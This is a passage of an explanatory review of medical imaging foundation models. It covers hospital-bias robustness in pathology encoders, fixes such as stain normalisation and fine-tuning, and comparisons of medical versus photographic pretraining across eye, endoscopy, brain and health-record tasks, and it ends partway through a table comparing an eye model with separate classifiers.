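Suppose 25 of a tile's 50 neighbours match it in both disease and hospital, 10 only in disease, 5 only in hospital and 10 in neither. The original index is 35/30, or 1.17, and the PathoROB index is 10/15, or 0.67. The PathoROB index always lies between 0 and 1, and its break-even point is 0.5. A score of 0.8 is therefore poor on the original index but fairly good on the PathoROB index.

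*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) summarised Kömen's findings before the journal published them. It reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 for robustness, and that models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69).

An average over PathoROB's three collections can hide a severe failure in one of them. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) score each collection separately in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The Camelyon collection contains lymph node tissue from five Dutch centres, and another covers cancer of the oesophagus.

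| Encoder | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophagus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Phikon | 0.623 | 0.011 | 0.795 | 0.476 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Phikon-v2's score of 0.019 means that, of the neighbours the index counts, 98% shared the tile's hospital and not its diagnosis.

Grisi and colleagues found a weakness in the index itself. On Camelyon, between 54% and 90% of the tiles had no neighbour of either useful kind among the 11 nearest, so they didn't count towards the score. The excluded tiles also differed between encoders. Grisi's team therefore proposed a measure that covers every tile:

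margin = (d_H − d_D) / (d_H + d_D)

Here d_D is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same disease from other hospitals, and d_H is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with a different disease from the same hospital. A positive margin means that disease affects the distances more than hospital does. Virchow2 had a median margin of 0.20 on Camelyon, which means d_H was about 1.5 times d_D, but 13% of its tiles had a margin of zero or below. For Hibou-L, the lowest-ranked of the 20 encoders, 99% of tiles did.

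### Could the models have seen the test images before?

A test at an outside hospital is valid only if the model has not already been trained on the test images. This is hard to establish for foundation models because their pretraining collections are enormous and developers often describe them only in part. Pretraining on unlabelled images can't reveal diagnoses, but it can adapt an encoder to a laboratory's stain and scanner, so the hospital no longer counts as unseen. Pretraining on images paired with reports could also reveal the diagnoses.

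TCGA is the main concern because it is public and widely used. It supplied every tile in de Jong's test and one of PathoROB's three collections, and nine of Grisi's 20 encoders were pretrained on it. One of them, Midnight-12k, was pretrained only on TCGA. It ranked first on the TCGA test but seventh on Camelyon, and a further analysis by Grisi and colleagues suggested that the overlap had helped. Phikon and Phikon-v2 were also pretrained on TCGA but gained no comparable advantage. Virchow was trained on the archive of Memorial Sloan Kettering, one of de Jong's five centres, so that centre was not new to Virchow either.

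Camelyon is a cleaner test because only one of the 20 encoders, GPFM, reports having trained on it. GPFM scored just 0.034 there, so training on a hospital's images evidently doesn't remove the hospital's influence on an encoder. It may even increase that influence, since an encoder trained on slides from several laboratories can learn to tell the laboratories apart.

The polyp, breast and skin comparison carries less of this risk. Kutlusan and Li chose DINOv2 partly because its developers had not trained it on medical images or outlines. However, its training images came from the web and all the test collections are public, so a few test images could have been among them, though without the outlines that the model had to draw.

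### Better than older networks, and still marked by the hospital

A July 2026 benchmark seems at first to contradict these findings. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas compared twelve pathology foundation models with two ResNets, an older type of image network. They froze every encoder and trained a linear probe on each of four collections of tiles.

In one test, a program altered the tiles in eleven ways, such as adding noise, blurring them or changing the stain, and looked for the most damaging version within a set limit. The score was the AUC averaged over progressively looser limits. In the other test, the team grouped tiles with similar embeddings and held back whole groups for testing, so that the test tiles looked unlike the training tiles. The stronger foundation models, including Virchow2 and UNI2, lost about 0.07 in AUC in this test, while the ResNets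 and some early pathology models lost up to 0.36.

Neither test holds out data from a real hospital. This probably explains why Phikon-v2 was among the most robust models when a program altered the images, but near the bottom when Grisi and colleagues compared actual hospitals. A simulated change of stain may leave out many of the differences between laboratories.

The study shows that newer pathology encoders are a better basis for a simple classifier than an older encoder is. Larger encoders did better, but with no clear gain beyond about 600 million weights. The older networks' weights stayed fixed, as in Nechaev's chest X-ray comparison, so it's unclear how a ResNet trained fully on the task would have done.

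Even with those limits, the two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. The benchmark measures whether an encoder represents disease clearly enough for a classifier to find it. The robustness index compares how strongly the encoder represents disease and the hospital a tile came from. An encoder can represent both well. On Camelyon, a tile's nearest neighbours under Virchow2 identified tumours with 98.8% accuracy and the hospital with 95.7%.

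A simplified encoder with two numbers per tile shows when differences between hospitals cause errors. The first number is +2 for tumour and −2 for normal tissue. The second is +3 for tiles from hospital A and −3 for tiles from hospital B. Nearest neighbours will usually share a hospital, because the gap between hospitals is wider than the gap between diagnoses. A linear probe trained on equal numbers of tumours from both hospitals still classifies every tile correctly, because it can give the second number no weight.

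Now suppose that all the tumours in the training data come from A and all the normal tissue from B. The probe separates the two groups most widely by weighting the numbers 4 to 6, in proportion to the gaps. A tumour from B then scores 4 × 2 − 6 × 3 = −10, so the probe classifies it as normal. It makes this mistake for every tumour from B, even though the encoder hasn't changed.

In Ebbert and Della Corte's own test on nine prostate slides from one hospital, a strong unwanted signal did little harm. Of the seven encoders tested, HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, made it easiest to tell which slide a tile came from, but it was also the most accurate at grading tissue on slides left out of training (59.7%). Virchow2 was among the least affected by slide identity and among the least accurate at grading (47.2%). Nine slides are far too few to rank encoders, but the results show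 that a low level of unwanted signal does not guarantee accuracy.

### Do hospital signals harm the diagnosis of a whole slide?

A diagnosis normally draws on thousands of tiles, and combining them might dilute the hospital signal. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with six pathology encoders, four collections of skin, breast and lung slides, and two methods of combining tiles. The study varied how closely the diagnosis was tied to the hospital in the training slides and always tested on slides with no such link.

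The study measured the link between hospital and diagnosis with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the diagnoses have the same proportions at both hospitals and 1 when each diagnosis comes from only one hospital. If each of two hospitals supplies 100 slides, and 75 are malignant at one and 25 at the other, V is 0.5. Similar values occur in practice. The pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% in Zech's chest X-rays would give a V of about 0.43 if the two hospitals supplied equal numbers of images.

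As V rose, accuracy fell across the encoders and collections, so the signals affect the slide-level diagnosis. The main score was accuracy averaged over the range of V, on which guessing would score 50%. With the simpler method of combining tiles, the six encoders averaged between 67% and 85%. On TCGA's breast cancer slides, CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders whose pretraining included text, scored 89% and 86%. The four trained on images alone scored between 62% and 67%.

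This result is promising for training with text, but the encoders also differed in other ways, so the improvement may not be due to the text alone. The score also combines accuracy on balanced data with resistance to the shortcut, so a model can score low without relying on the hospital. Two of the four collections come from TCGA, so overlap is again a possible problem. The study covers only pairs of hospitals.

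Grisi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on tiles and found that encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the link strengthened. The rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals that had supplied training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at hospitals that had not. A developer could therefore use the margin to screen out risky encoders before training a classifier, although calculating it requires labelled tiles from several hospitals.

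### Repairs

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each image to match a reference. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* and found that it made little difference to accuracy at a hospital left out of training, and in some cases reduced it slightly. They also tried adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal which hospital an image came from, and it generally made the encoders worse.

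Correcting the embeddings afterwards has not reliably helped either. Carretero and colleagues used ComBat, a statistical method that shifts and rescales each hospital's embeddings to remove differences between hospitals. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, collection and method. It often raised the score on Camelyon slides but almost always lowered it on TCGA's breast cancer slides. One possible reason is that differences between hospitals overlap with differences between diseases, so removing the hospital differences also removes some of the disease differences.

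Changing the encoder itself looks more effective. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders without labels to make them less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the highest score was 0.924, still below 1. On Camelyon, whose five centres were not part of the fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.019 to 0.702. The older Phikon's rose only from 0.011 to 0.244, so hospital signals still dominated its embeddings.

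This didn't worsen the encoders' results elsewhere, and their average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, a company that has released two of the fine-tuned encoders, so an independent replication would be valuable. They acknowledge that the index doesn't directly measure whether a particular diagnosis becomes more reliable at a new hospital.

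GLMP, the system from Zhang's team, uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe groups of tiles in words, with instructions to cover the cells and tissue structure but not the colour or brightness. A text encoder then turns the description into an embedding. Anything the description leaves out, including most of the hospital's signature, can't reach the classifier through this embedding.

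The researchers tested GLMP with the kind of training data that misled the two-number encoder. All the normal tissue came from one Dutch hospital and all the tumours from another, and the hospitals were swapped in the test tiles. Classifiers built on ordinary pathology encoders had learned to recognise the hospital, so their AUCs fell almost to zero, far worse than guessing. GLMP's AUC stayed nearly perfect. Stain normalisation helped the ordinary encoders here, but they still performed worse than GLMP.

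On lung cancer slides from three institutions, GLMP was the most accurate model at an institution left out of training, although some encoders beat it when every institution contributed training data. This evidence comes from 56 Camelyon slides and 30 TCGA slides, and nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini was trained on them. Zhang and colleagues also used two collections published after Gemini's knowledge cutoff, but not for these two tests. GLMP also relies on Virchow2 to group the tiles, which could still introduce some information about the hospital.

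The simplest fix may be to choose the training slides well. In the sarcoma study *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, foundation models performed particularly well on new stains and scanners when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Developers can also match disease rates across hospitals, as in Zech's experiment. Both measures require labelled slides from more than one laboratory, but not a new encoder.

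### African brain scans

Most of the collections above, and most of the data used to pretrain medical foundation models, come from Europe or North America. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on MRI scans from sub-Saharan Africa. None of the four is reported to have been pretrained on the test collections.

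The team had 146 African examinations for outlining brain tumours and used half of them for training in each run. It compared them with 150 Dutch examinations. The table shows Dice scores from a single type of scan. BrainIAC and 3DINO are general encoders, and the team attached a trainable decoder to each.

| Model | African scans | Dutch scans, 75 for training | Dutch scans, 700 for training |
|---|---|---|---|
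| U-Net from scratch | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| BrainIAC | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3DINO | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Both foundation models beat the U-Net on the African scans, 3DINO by a wide margin, but with 700 Dutch scans for training, the U-Net caught up. Mouheb and colleagues conclude that the small size of African collections is a bigger obstacle than any built-in bias in the models against African patients.

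These scores don't show how the models would do at an unseen hospital, because the models had trained on scans from the same African collection. MedSAM2, a model built for outlining, had no such training and scored 0.86. But with each scan, the team gave it a box around the tumour on the middle slice, taken from the expert's outline. In a clinic, someone would have to draw that box. The U-Net had to find the tumour without one.

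Pretraining made almost no difference to detecting dementia. On scans from 50 Nigerians, a network trained from scratch had an AUC of 0.85, and the best foundation model had 0.86. Mouheb and colleagues suggest that pretrained features are better suited to locating a visible tumour than to recognising subtle changes across the whole brain. The Nigerian data can't show whether they are right, because the people with dementia differed greatly in age from the healthy ones, so any of the models may have been detecting age instead.

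## Which pretraining works best: medical data, ordinary photographs or labelled data?

Self-supervised pretraining on medical data has two cheaper alternatives. Developers can download an encoder that someone else trained on everyday photographs, or pretrain on existing labels, such as the outcomes in health records. None of the three is best for every task. Encoders trained on photographs do well on many eye images, medical data has worked best in endoscopy and brain imaging, and pretraining on labels works best when the labels match the final task.

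Many medical models are trained on both ordinary photographs and medical images. RETFound, for example, started from weights learned on ordinary photographs, so comparing it with a model trained only on such photographs mainly tests whether the extra medical training was worthwhile.

### A small photograph model against RETFound

Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, trained 12 or 13 model configurations on each of four eye tasks at a hospital in Zurich. One task was to sort OCT scans into eight categories. The other three used colour photographs of the retina to detect glaucoma, grade diabetic retinopathy and grade diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The team trained each of four network designs from random weights and, separately, from weights learned on ImageNet photographs. They trained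 RETFound only from its own pretrained weights.

On every task, pretrained models were more accurate than models trained from scratch. The average gain was 5 percentage points on OCT, 9 on glaucoma, 11 on macular oedema and 18 on retinopathy. The two groups are not quite comparable, because some designs appeared only in the pretrained group. Within a single design, the gain ranged from 4 points (a ConvNeXt network on macular oedema) to 24 (a standard vision transformer on retinopathy).

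The kind of pretraining data mattered much less. The table compares the accuracy of SwinV2-tiny, a compact network pretrained on photographs, with that of the best RETFound version on each task.

| Task | Images in the collection | SwinV2-tiny (28 million weights) | RETFound (303 million weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCT, eight categories | 24,000 | 97.93% | 97.29% |
| Macular oedema, three grades | 2,264 | 99.24% | 99.06% |
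| Glaucoma, three classes | 114,381 | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 143,669 | 69.61% | 71.15% |

The small network was narrowly ahead on three tasks. On macular oedema, the gap would be only four images even if the team had tested on the entire collection.

RETFound's lead on retinopathy also depends on the measure. Accuracy gives more weight to common grades. On an F1 score that counts every grade equally, SwinV2-tiny was marginally ahead on retinopathy (0.702 against 0.700) and RETFound was ahead on glaucoma (0.867 against 0.848). RETFound had the higher AUC on both. The results therefore don't clearly support Isztl and colleagues' conclusion that retinal pretraining helps only with retinopathy, though they do show that SwinV2-tiny, at one eleventh of RETFound's size, did about as well on all four tasks.

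The study has other limits. For each model, the team reported the best validation accuracy from 100 passes through the training data. The best of 100 scores is partly luck, so gaps of less than a point mean little. None of the tests used data from an outside hospital, where pretrained models have shown some of their clearest advantages. The team also trained on all the available labels and acknowledges that it did not test how the models perform when labels are scarce.

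RETFound and SwinV2-tiny differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so comparing them can't show whether retinal images are better training material than photographs. The comparison can still help a developer decide which model to download.

### Adding retinal images to a photograph encoder

A cleaner test compares an encoder trained on ordinary photographs with a version of it given further medical training. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (Budimir, Gong and colleagues, 2026) included this comparison. It used DINOv3, trained on 1.7 billion photographs, and a version of RETFound that started with DINOv3's weights and continued training on the original RETFound's retinal photographs. Both encoders had the same architecture. The team kept them fixed and trained only a small output layer to outline structures in the retina.

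The additional retinal training lowered the average Dice score (out of 100) for the optic disc and four kinds of diabetic lesion from 45.7 to 42.4, and the score for blood vessels from 60.6 to 54.6. The training may still have helped with diagnosis. Developers have mostly tested RETFound and its successors on classifying whole images, and an encoder can improve at that while losing the fine spatial detail that outlining needs. Fine-tuning might also have reversed some of the drop in scores.

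*Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders on a type of image that RETFound's training did not include. Each ultra-widefield image covers about 80% of the retina. The researchers cut each image into 25 overlapping patches, computed an embedding for each patch, and trained a small network to weight and combine the embeddings.

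The main task was to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). The score was the quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the experts' grades:

kappa = 1 − Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of images with true grade i and predicted grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A mistake of three grades counts nine times as much as a mistake of one. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

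| Pretraining | Encoder fixed | Last block of the encoder also trained |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 1.7 billion photographs | 0.863 | 0.895 |
| DINO, ImageNet photographs | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet photographs with labels | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Masked autoencoder, ImageNet photographs | 0.533 | 0.820 |
| Masked autoencoder, about 100,000 ultra-widefield images | 0.325 | 0.544 |

With the encoder fixed, DINOv3 and the original DINO were effectively tied, although DINOv3 was trained on roughly a thousand times as many photographs. DINOv3 had a larger lead on a second task, deciding whether a patient needed a referral, with an AUC of 0.903 against 0.852 for the next best encoder, but that test had only 52 images.

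The encoder trained on retinal images came last by a wide margin, but Gong and colleagues warn against blaming the retinal data. That encoder was smaller than the others in the table and learned from far fewer images. Pixel prediction probably contributed too, since the masked autoencoder trained on photographs also did badly until the team trained its last block.

The three ImageNet encoders allow a fairer comparison, because they share a network design, were trained on the same photographs and differ mainly in training method. DINO did slightly better than the encoder trained with labels, and the masked autoencoder did much worse. The choice between these two label-free methods therefore mattered far more than whether labels were used.

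### Endoscopy, where medical images won

Among medical specialties that use ordinary colour images, endoscopy provides the best case for medical pretraining. GastroNet-5M contains 4,820,653 images from about 500,000 endoscopy procedures at eight Dutch medical centres. A model trained on it without labels outperformed other models on 17 endoscopy tasks, including classification and outlining, according to a review by Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori*. The review also describes a comparison of three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, MoCo and DINO, in which pretraining on endoscopy images with DINO significantly outperformed every kind of pretraining on photographs and gave more robust models.

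This result is harder to dismiss than a win over a single weak baseline. It also counts against the idea that medical pretraining is needed only when the images look unlike photographs, because an endoscope is a colour camera and its pictures resemble everyday photographs more than MRI scans do.

The variety of the data may explain part of the difference from the retinal results. GastroNet-5M covers eight centres and half a million procedures, whereas most of RETFound's images came from patients with diabetes at one hospital. Neither project's comparison tested this directly by varying the number of hospitals while keeping the number of images the same.

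Robustness to poor images may matter as much as average accuracy. *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence* describes preliminary experiments in which pretraining on GastroNet-5M made a model more resistant to artificially added faults such as a blurry lens, motion blur and bad lighting. These faults are common in real procedures, so a collection of routine images contains many examples of them, while photographs on the web are more likely to be sharp and well lit.

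The effect of pretraining is harder to measure in a finished product. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* describes software for detecting early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The second version of the software switched to fully self-supervised pretraining on GastroNet-5M. The developers made five other major changes at the same time, including raising the number of task-specific training images from about 14,000 to 39,000 and using a network with more than six times as many weights. A better score for the new version would therefore be weak evidence that the new pretraining helped.

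### Brain scans from routine care

Brain scans are less like photographs, and three-dimensional head scans are rare on the public web because they can reveal a patient's face. In *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their model, NeuroVFM, on 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes that the University of Michigan's health system had collected over two decades of routine care. They did almost no manual selection.

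The training method combines ideas from masked autoencoders and DINO. It hides about 85% of a scan, and a student network encodes the rest. A predictor then estimates the embeddings that a slowly updated teacher network gives to the hidden regions. The model does not reproduce pixels, and this stage uses no labels or reports.

To test NeuroVFM, the team kept the encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on diagnoses that a language model had extracted from radiology reports. The test set contained more than 21,000 CT and 29,000 MRI examinations from the same health system in the following year. The average AUC was 0.927 across 82 CT diagnoses and 0.925 across 74 MRI diagnoses. NeuroVFM beat DINOv3, as well as BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million images and captions in medical papers. It also beat HLIP, which the team trained on the same health system's scans together with their reports.

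DINOv3 and BiomedCLIP process a scan slice by slice, while NeuroVFM takes the whole volume, so their lower scores don't come from the training data alone. The team partly controlled for this difference by training two more models on the Michigan scans, a DINOv2 model that used slices and a masked autoencoder that used volumes. Both scored below NeuroVFM, so its success depended on the training method as well as the data.

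AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026), which covers the version later published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that NeuroVFM sometimes needed less than half as many labelled examples of a rare condition to match a competing model. Kondepudi and colleagues derived such figures by fitting straight lines to the results:

F1 = a + b · log₁₀ n

where n is the number of positive training examples. If two models have the same slope b but their values of a differ by d, the weaker one needs 10^(d/b) times as many positives to catch up. With a slope of 0.10 and a difference of 0.03, that is about twice as many. A gain of only 0.03 in F1 can therefore count as halving the labels.

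NeuroVFM's lead was less consistent on public research scans. BiomedCLIP was better at estimating age from an MRI scan. DINOv3 did about as well as NeuroVFM when the team trained Alzheimer's classifiers on one research collection and tested them on two others. NeuroVFM was much better at telling whether a bleed was on the left or the right. The team suspects that DINOv3 had learned to ignore mirror reversal because its training flips images at random. NeuroVFM's training also flips scans, but it flips the student's and teacher's inputs together, so training doesn't reward the model for ignoring the side.

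The AZoLifeSciences article also describes a week-long trial in which NeuroVFM, paired with a language model, drafted findings for more than 1,100 examinations. A system based on those drafts sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for one based on GPT-5. NeuroVFM's reports still missed the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients who had one. General-purpose models newer than GPT-5 might do better.

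The study doesn't test whether routine hospital scans are better for pretraining than the curated collections that researchers assemble, usually around one disease. It is often taken as evidence that they are, but none of the main models it compares with NeuroVFM were trained on such a collection. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) describes one possible comparison, Neuro-SimCLR, which was trained on 44,958 brain scans from 11 public datasets. But NeuroVFM was trained on more than 100 times as many scans and with a different method, so even a direct comparison would not isolate the effect of curation.

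Later work supports the broader case for pretraining on hospital archives. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-JEPA*, pretrained a similar model on 1.55 million routine MRI scans. It had the best overall results on 47 tasks from three health systems and 12 public datasets. The benefit of adding reports is less clear. NeuroVFM beat HLIP without learning from text, but *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes a model trained on 9.1 million Michigan scans that does learn from it.

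Training on medical data also need not take very much computing. NeuroVFM's main training run took less than 1,000 hours of graphics processor time, and RETFound's took about 2,700, though on different hardware. For most developers, getting access to millions of scans is probably a bigger obstacle than the computing.

### Pretraining on outcomes

Health records need less manual labelling because they already contain many outcomes that can serve as labels. *Benchmarking of pre-training strategies for electronic health record foundation models* (Mataraso, D’Souza and colleagues, 2025) used Stanford's records to compare pretraining with and without such labels. The task was to predict which patients would have a major cardiac event within 12 months of receiving doxorubicin, a cancer drug that can damage the heart. Only 5,525 patients had received it.

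The team pretrained two models on the records of 405,679 other patients who had taken drugs for high blood pressure. One model learned to fill in hidden events in these records, and the other learned to predict the patients' cardiac events. The team then fine-tuned both on the doxorubicin patients and compared them with a model that had no pretraining. It also repeated the fine-tuning with death within 12 months as the target.

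| Pretraining | Cardiac events, AUC | Cardiac events, AUPRC | Deaths, AUC | Deaths, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Filling in hidden events | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Predicting cardiac events | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Pretraining on labels was clearly best for cardiac events, and self-supervision barely helped. The labelled model did better because it could train for the same task on about 80 times as many cases, 41,653 in the larger group compared with 521 in the doxorubicin group. The patients were different, but much of what predicts these events is evidently the same in both groups.

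Fine-tuning changed this model very little. Of the 50 record entries that received the most attention before fine-tuning, 48 were still in the top 50 afterwards. None of the self-supervised model's original top 50 remained. Its pretraining had not singled out the entries that matter for the heart, and a few hundred cardiac events were probably too few to make up for that.

The order reversed for deaths, where the self-supervised model came first and the labelled one last. The differences are small, and with 574 deaths, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01. It is therefore uncertain whether pretraining on the wrong target did harm, but it certainly gave no benefit. The study covers only two outcomes at one medical centre.

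*Gastro-BaseNet*, an earlier endoscopy model, fits the same pattern. It was pretrained to classify labelled images of stomach lesions, and it recognised stomach cancer and ulcers better than a network pretrained on ImageNet. Both diseases were among the pretraining labels, so the advantage could come from the matching labels, the medical images or both.

### What should decide the choice?

If developers know the final task and the records already contain the outcome, the Stanford results favour pretraining on that outcome in the largest similar group of patients. This approach is less useful for images, where labels often require an expert. It doesn't suit an encoder that others will use for tasks not yet chosen, and self-supervision is the safer choice in that case.

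The amount of task-specific data can change which pretraining works best. Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection*, trained models on normal OCT scans, some with artificial defects added, and then tested how well they detected diseased ones. With 0.5% of the training scans (about 240), RETFound was the best of three encoders, with an AUC of 0.766. With all 48,286, a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 0.921 and RETFound 0.859. RETFound may therefore have an advantage at a hospital with a few hundred images that the Zurich study missed because it used large labelled collections. DINOv3, the strongest encoder on ultra-widefield images, came last here at every training-set size, so a ranking on one kind of eye image may not hold for another.

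Pretraining seems to help more on harder tasks, but the evidence is thin. In Zurich, it helped most on retinopathy grading, the hardest task. It helped second most on macular oedema, the task with the highest accuracy, probably because the dataset for that task was so small. Hard tasks also don't always need medical pretraining, since encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs graded retinopathy well on ultra-widefield images.

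How much a type of medical image differs from ordinary photographs is the least reliable guide to which pretraining works best. It fits the brain scan results but not the endoscopy ones. The visual structure of the pretraining images may be a better guide than whether they are medical. Budimir and colleagues also tested a DINOv3 encoder trained on 493 million satellite images, on the theory that rivers and roads branch much as blood vessels do. On ultra-widefield images, it outlined haemorrhages better than the version trained on photographs (42.5 against 37.3) and vessels slightly better (47.9 against 46.4). On the lesions and optic disc in ordinary retinal photographs, it scored 48.0, higher than both RETFound versions in the study, although its pretraining included no medical images.

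A developer can usually find out which pretraining works best for a particular task by testing several encoders on the same labelled images. Fine-tuning three models of RETFound's size on 1,000 images would take about three and a half hours on one inexpensive graphics processor.

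## Can one set of weights serve many medical tasks, and what happens when it is wrong?

Developers can fine-tune a separate copy of one pretrained encoder for each task, or use the same weights for every task and change only a small output layer or the instruction. A shared set of weights is easier to maintain, but training it for one task can change its results on another.

### How tasks help and hurt each other

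To train one network on several labelled tasks at once, developers usually minimise a weighted sum of the tasks' errors:

total error = Σₜ λₜ · errorₜ(W, hₜ)

W is the set of shared weights, hₜ is the output layer used only for task t, and λₜ is how much that task counts in training. Each training step changes the shared weights by the sum of the changes that training on each task separately would make. Suppose two tasks count equally, and training on the first alone would raise a particular weight by 3 units while training on the second alone would raise it by 2. Training on both raises it by 5, and performance on both tasks improves. If training on the second task alone would instead lower the weight by 2, training on both still raises it by 1, and performance on the second task gets worse.

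A rare disease can gain a lot from sharing weights with a common one. A network can't learn what lung tissue, blood vessels and fluid look like from fifty scans of a rare lung tumour, but it can from ten thousand scans labelled for pneumonia. But the imbalance can also harm the tumour task, because if developers sample every image equally often, only 0.5% of the images show the tumour, and the network will lose a feature that only the tumour task needs whenever losing it helps with pneumonia. Raising λ for the tumour protects the feature but makes it easier for the network to memorise the fifty scans.

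An embedding also has limited room for detail. A scan of 256 by 256 by 256 voxels contains nearly 17 million numbers, which an encoder may reduce to about a thousand. A summary of the whole brain is enough to estimate how much it has shrunk, but tracing an artery two voxels wide requires exact positions. Training an encoder to produce good summaries does little to preserve those positions.

### No overall winner among 3D models

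If developers fine-tune a separate copy for each task, the tasks no longer compete, but one encoder may still be a poor starting point for some of them. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 pretrained encoders and two networks trained from scratch on the same 14 tasks. Nine tasks required outlining structures on three-dimensional scans, and the other five required one diagnosis or number per scan.

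No model ranked in the top three on all 14 tasks. Seven models won the nine outlining tasks, and none reached the top three on more than four of them. A convolutional network (the older type, which slides small filters across an image) pretrained with SimCLR ranked first for multiple sclerosis lesions and 21st for brain arteries. A vision transformer pretrained by masking ranked first for the arteries and 16th for the lesions.

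DINO3D came closer to being general on the whole-scan tasks. It ranked first at detecting mild cognitive impairment and at estimating brain age and time since a stroke, and second at identifying a tumour mutation. But it ranked 14th at predicting survival, which depends partly on treatment and events after the scan.

Ranks can make tiny differences look large, so the difference in scores matters more. For four of the outlining tasks, Tang and colleagues picked models by their ranks on the other tasks. On average, the top choice scored 3.6 Dice points (out of 100) below the best of the 23 models. Fine-tuning the top three choices and keeping the best one reduced the gap to 1.1 points. A developer who always uses the same encoder would therefore usually get a workable model, though not the best available. These averages are rough, because two of the four tasks used labels of the heart's arteries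 that the team describes as provisional or still under review.

The two networks trained from scratch did surprisingly well on some tasks. One came second for brain age and third for time since a stroke, ahead of all seven networks of the same design pretrained on the full version of OpenMind, a collection of about 114,000 head and neck scans. Pretraining on head scans would be expected to help with brain age. The other network trained from scratch came second for survival. But the first ranked near the bottom for kidney tumours and brain arteries, so training from scratch was no safer than pretraining as a general policy.

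Nine of the 14 tasks behind these results involved the brain, and 17 of the 21 pretrained encoders were trained on OpenMind data. The team averaged results over three splits of the data but did not repeat the training on each split, so some changes in rank may be due to chance.

Pretraining on more varied data has not produced one model that is best at every task either. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, pretrained on 2.1 million scans of the whole body and produced two models. The scans included CT, MRI and positron emission tomography (PET), which shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. Their convolutional network was better at outlining, while their transformer was better at classifying whole scans, finding similar ones and supporting report writing.

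On 34 outlining datasets, the convolutional network beat nnU-Net by 1.9 Dice points on average. nnU-Net is a program that configures a separate U-Net for each dataset and trains it from scratch. None of the other foundation models in the comparison beat nnU-Net, although many of their developers had reported gains on narrower tests. For classification, the transformer's AUC was 0.083 higher than with training from scratch, but its average of 0.748 was no better than the 0.749 of an earlier foundation model, CT-FM.

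Developers can't yet assume that convolutional networks suit outlining and transformers suit diagnosis. In Tang's benchmark, convolutional networks also did better than transformers pretrained on the same data by the same method in 22 of 25 whole-scan comparisons. The two projects used different networks and pretraining data, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

### One eye model against fourteen classifiers

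The best case for using one set of weights for many tasks comes from eye disease. In *VOLMO*, Qin, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with two billion weights that also accepts images. Training began with 86,965 pictures and captions from eye journals, followed by 26,929 labelled images covering 12 conditions, and then 913 case reports. The team turned each label into a question and answer, so a user selects the task by asking, for example, whether an image shows diabetic retinopathy.

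For comparison, the team trained 14 RETFound classifiers, one for each of the 12 conditions and two for grading severity. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Task | RETFound, separate classifiers | VOLMO, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 12 conditions | 80.9 | 87.4 |
| Nevus (a pigmented spot) | 60.1 | 84.5 |
| Blocked blood vessel | 94.9 | 87.8 |
| Severity of a macular hole | 68.1 | 92.6 |
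| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 43.4 | 46.8 |
| Macular degeneration, UK Biobank | 46.4 | 64.6 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, UK Biobank | 53.4 | 49.9 |

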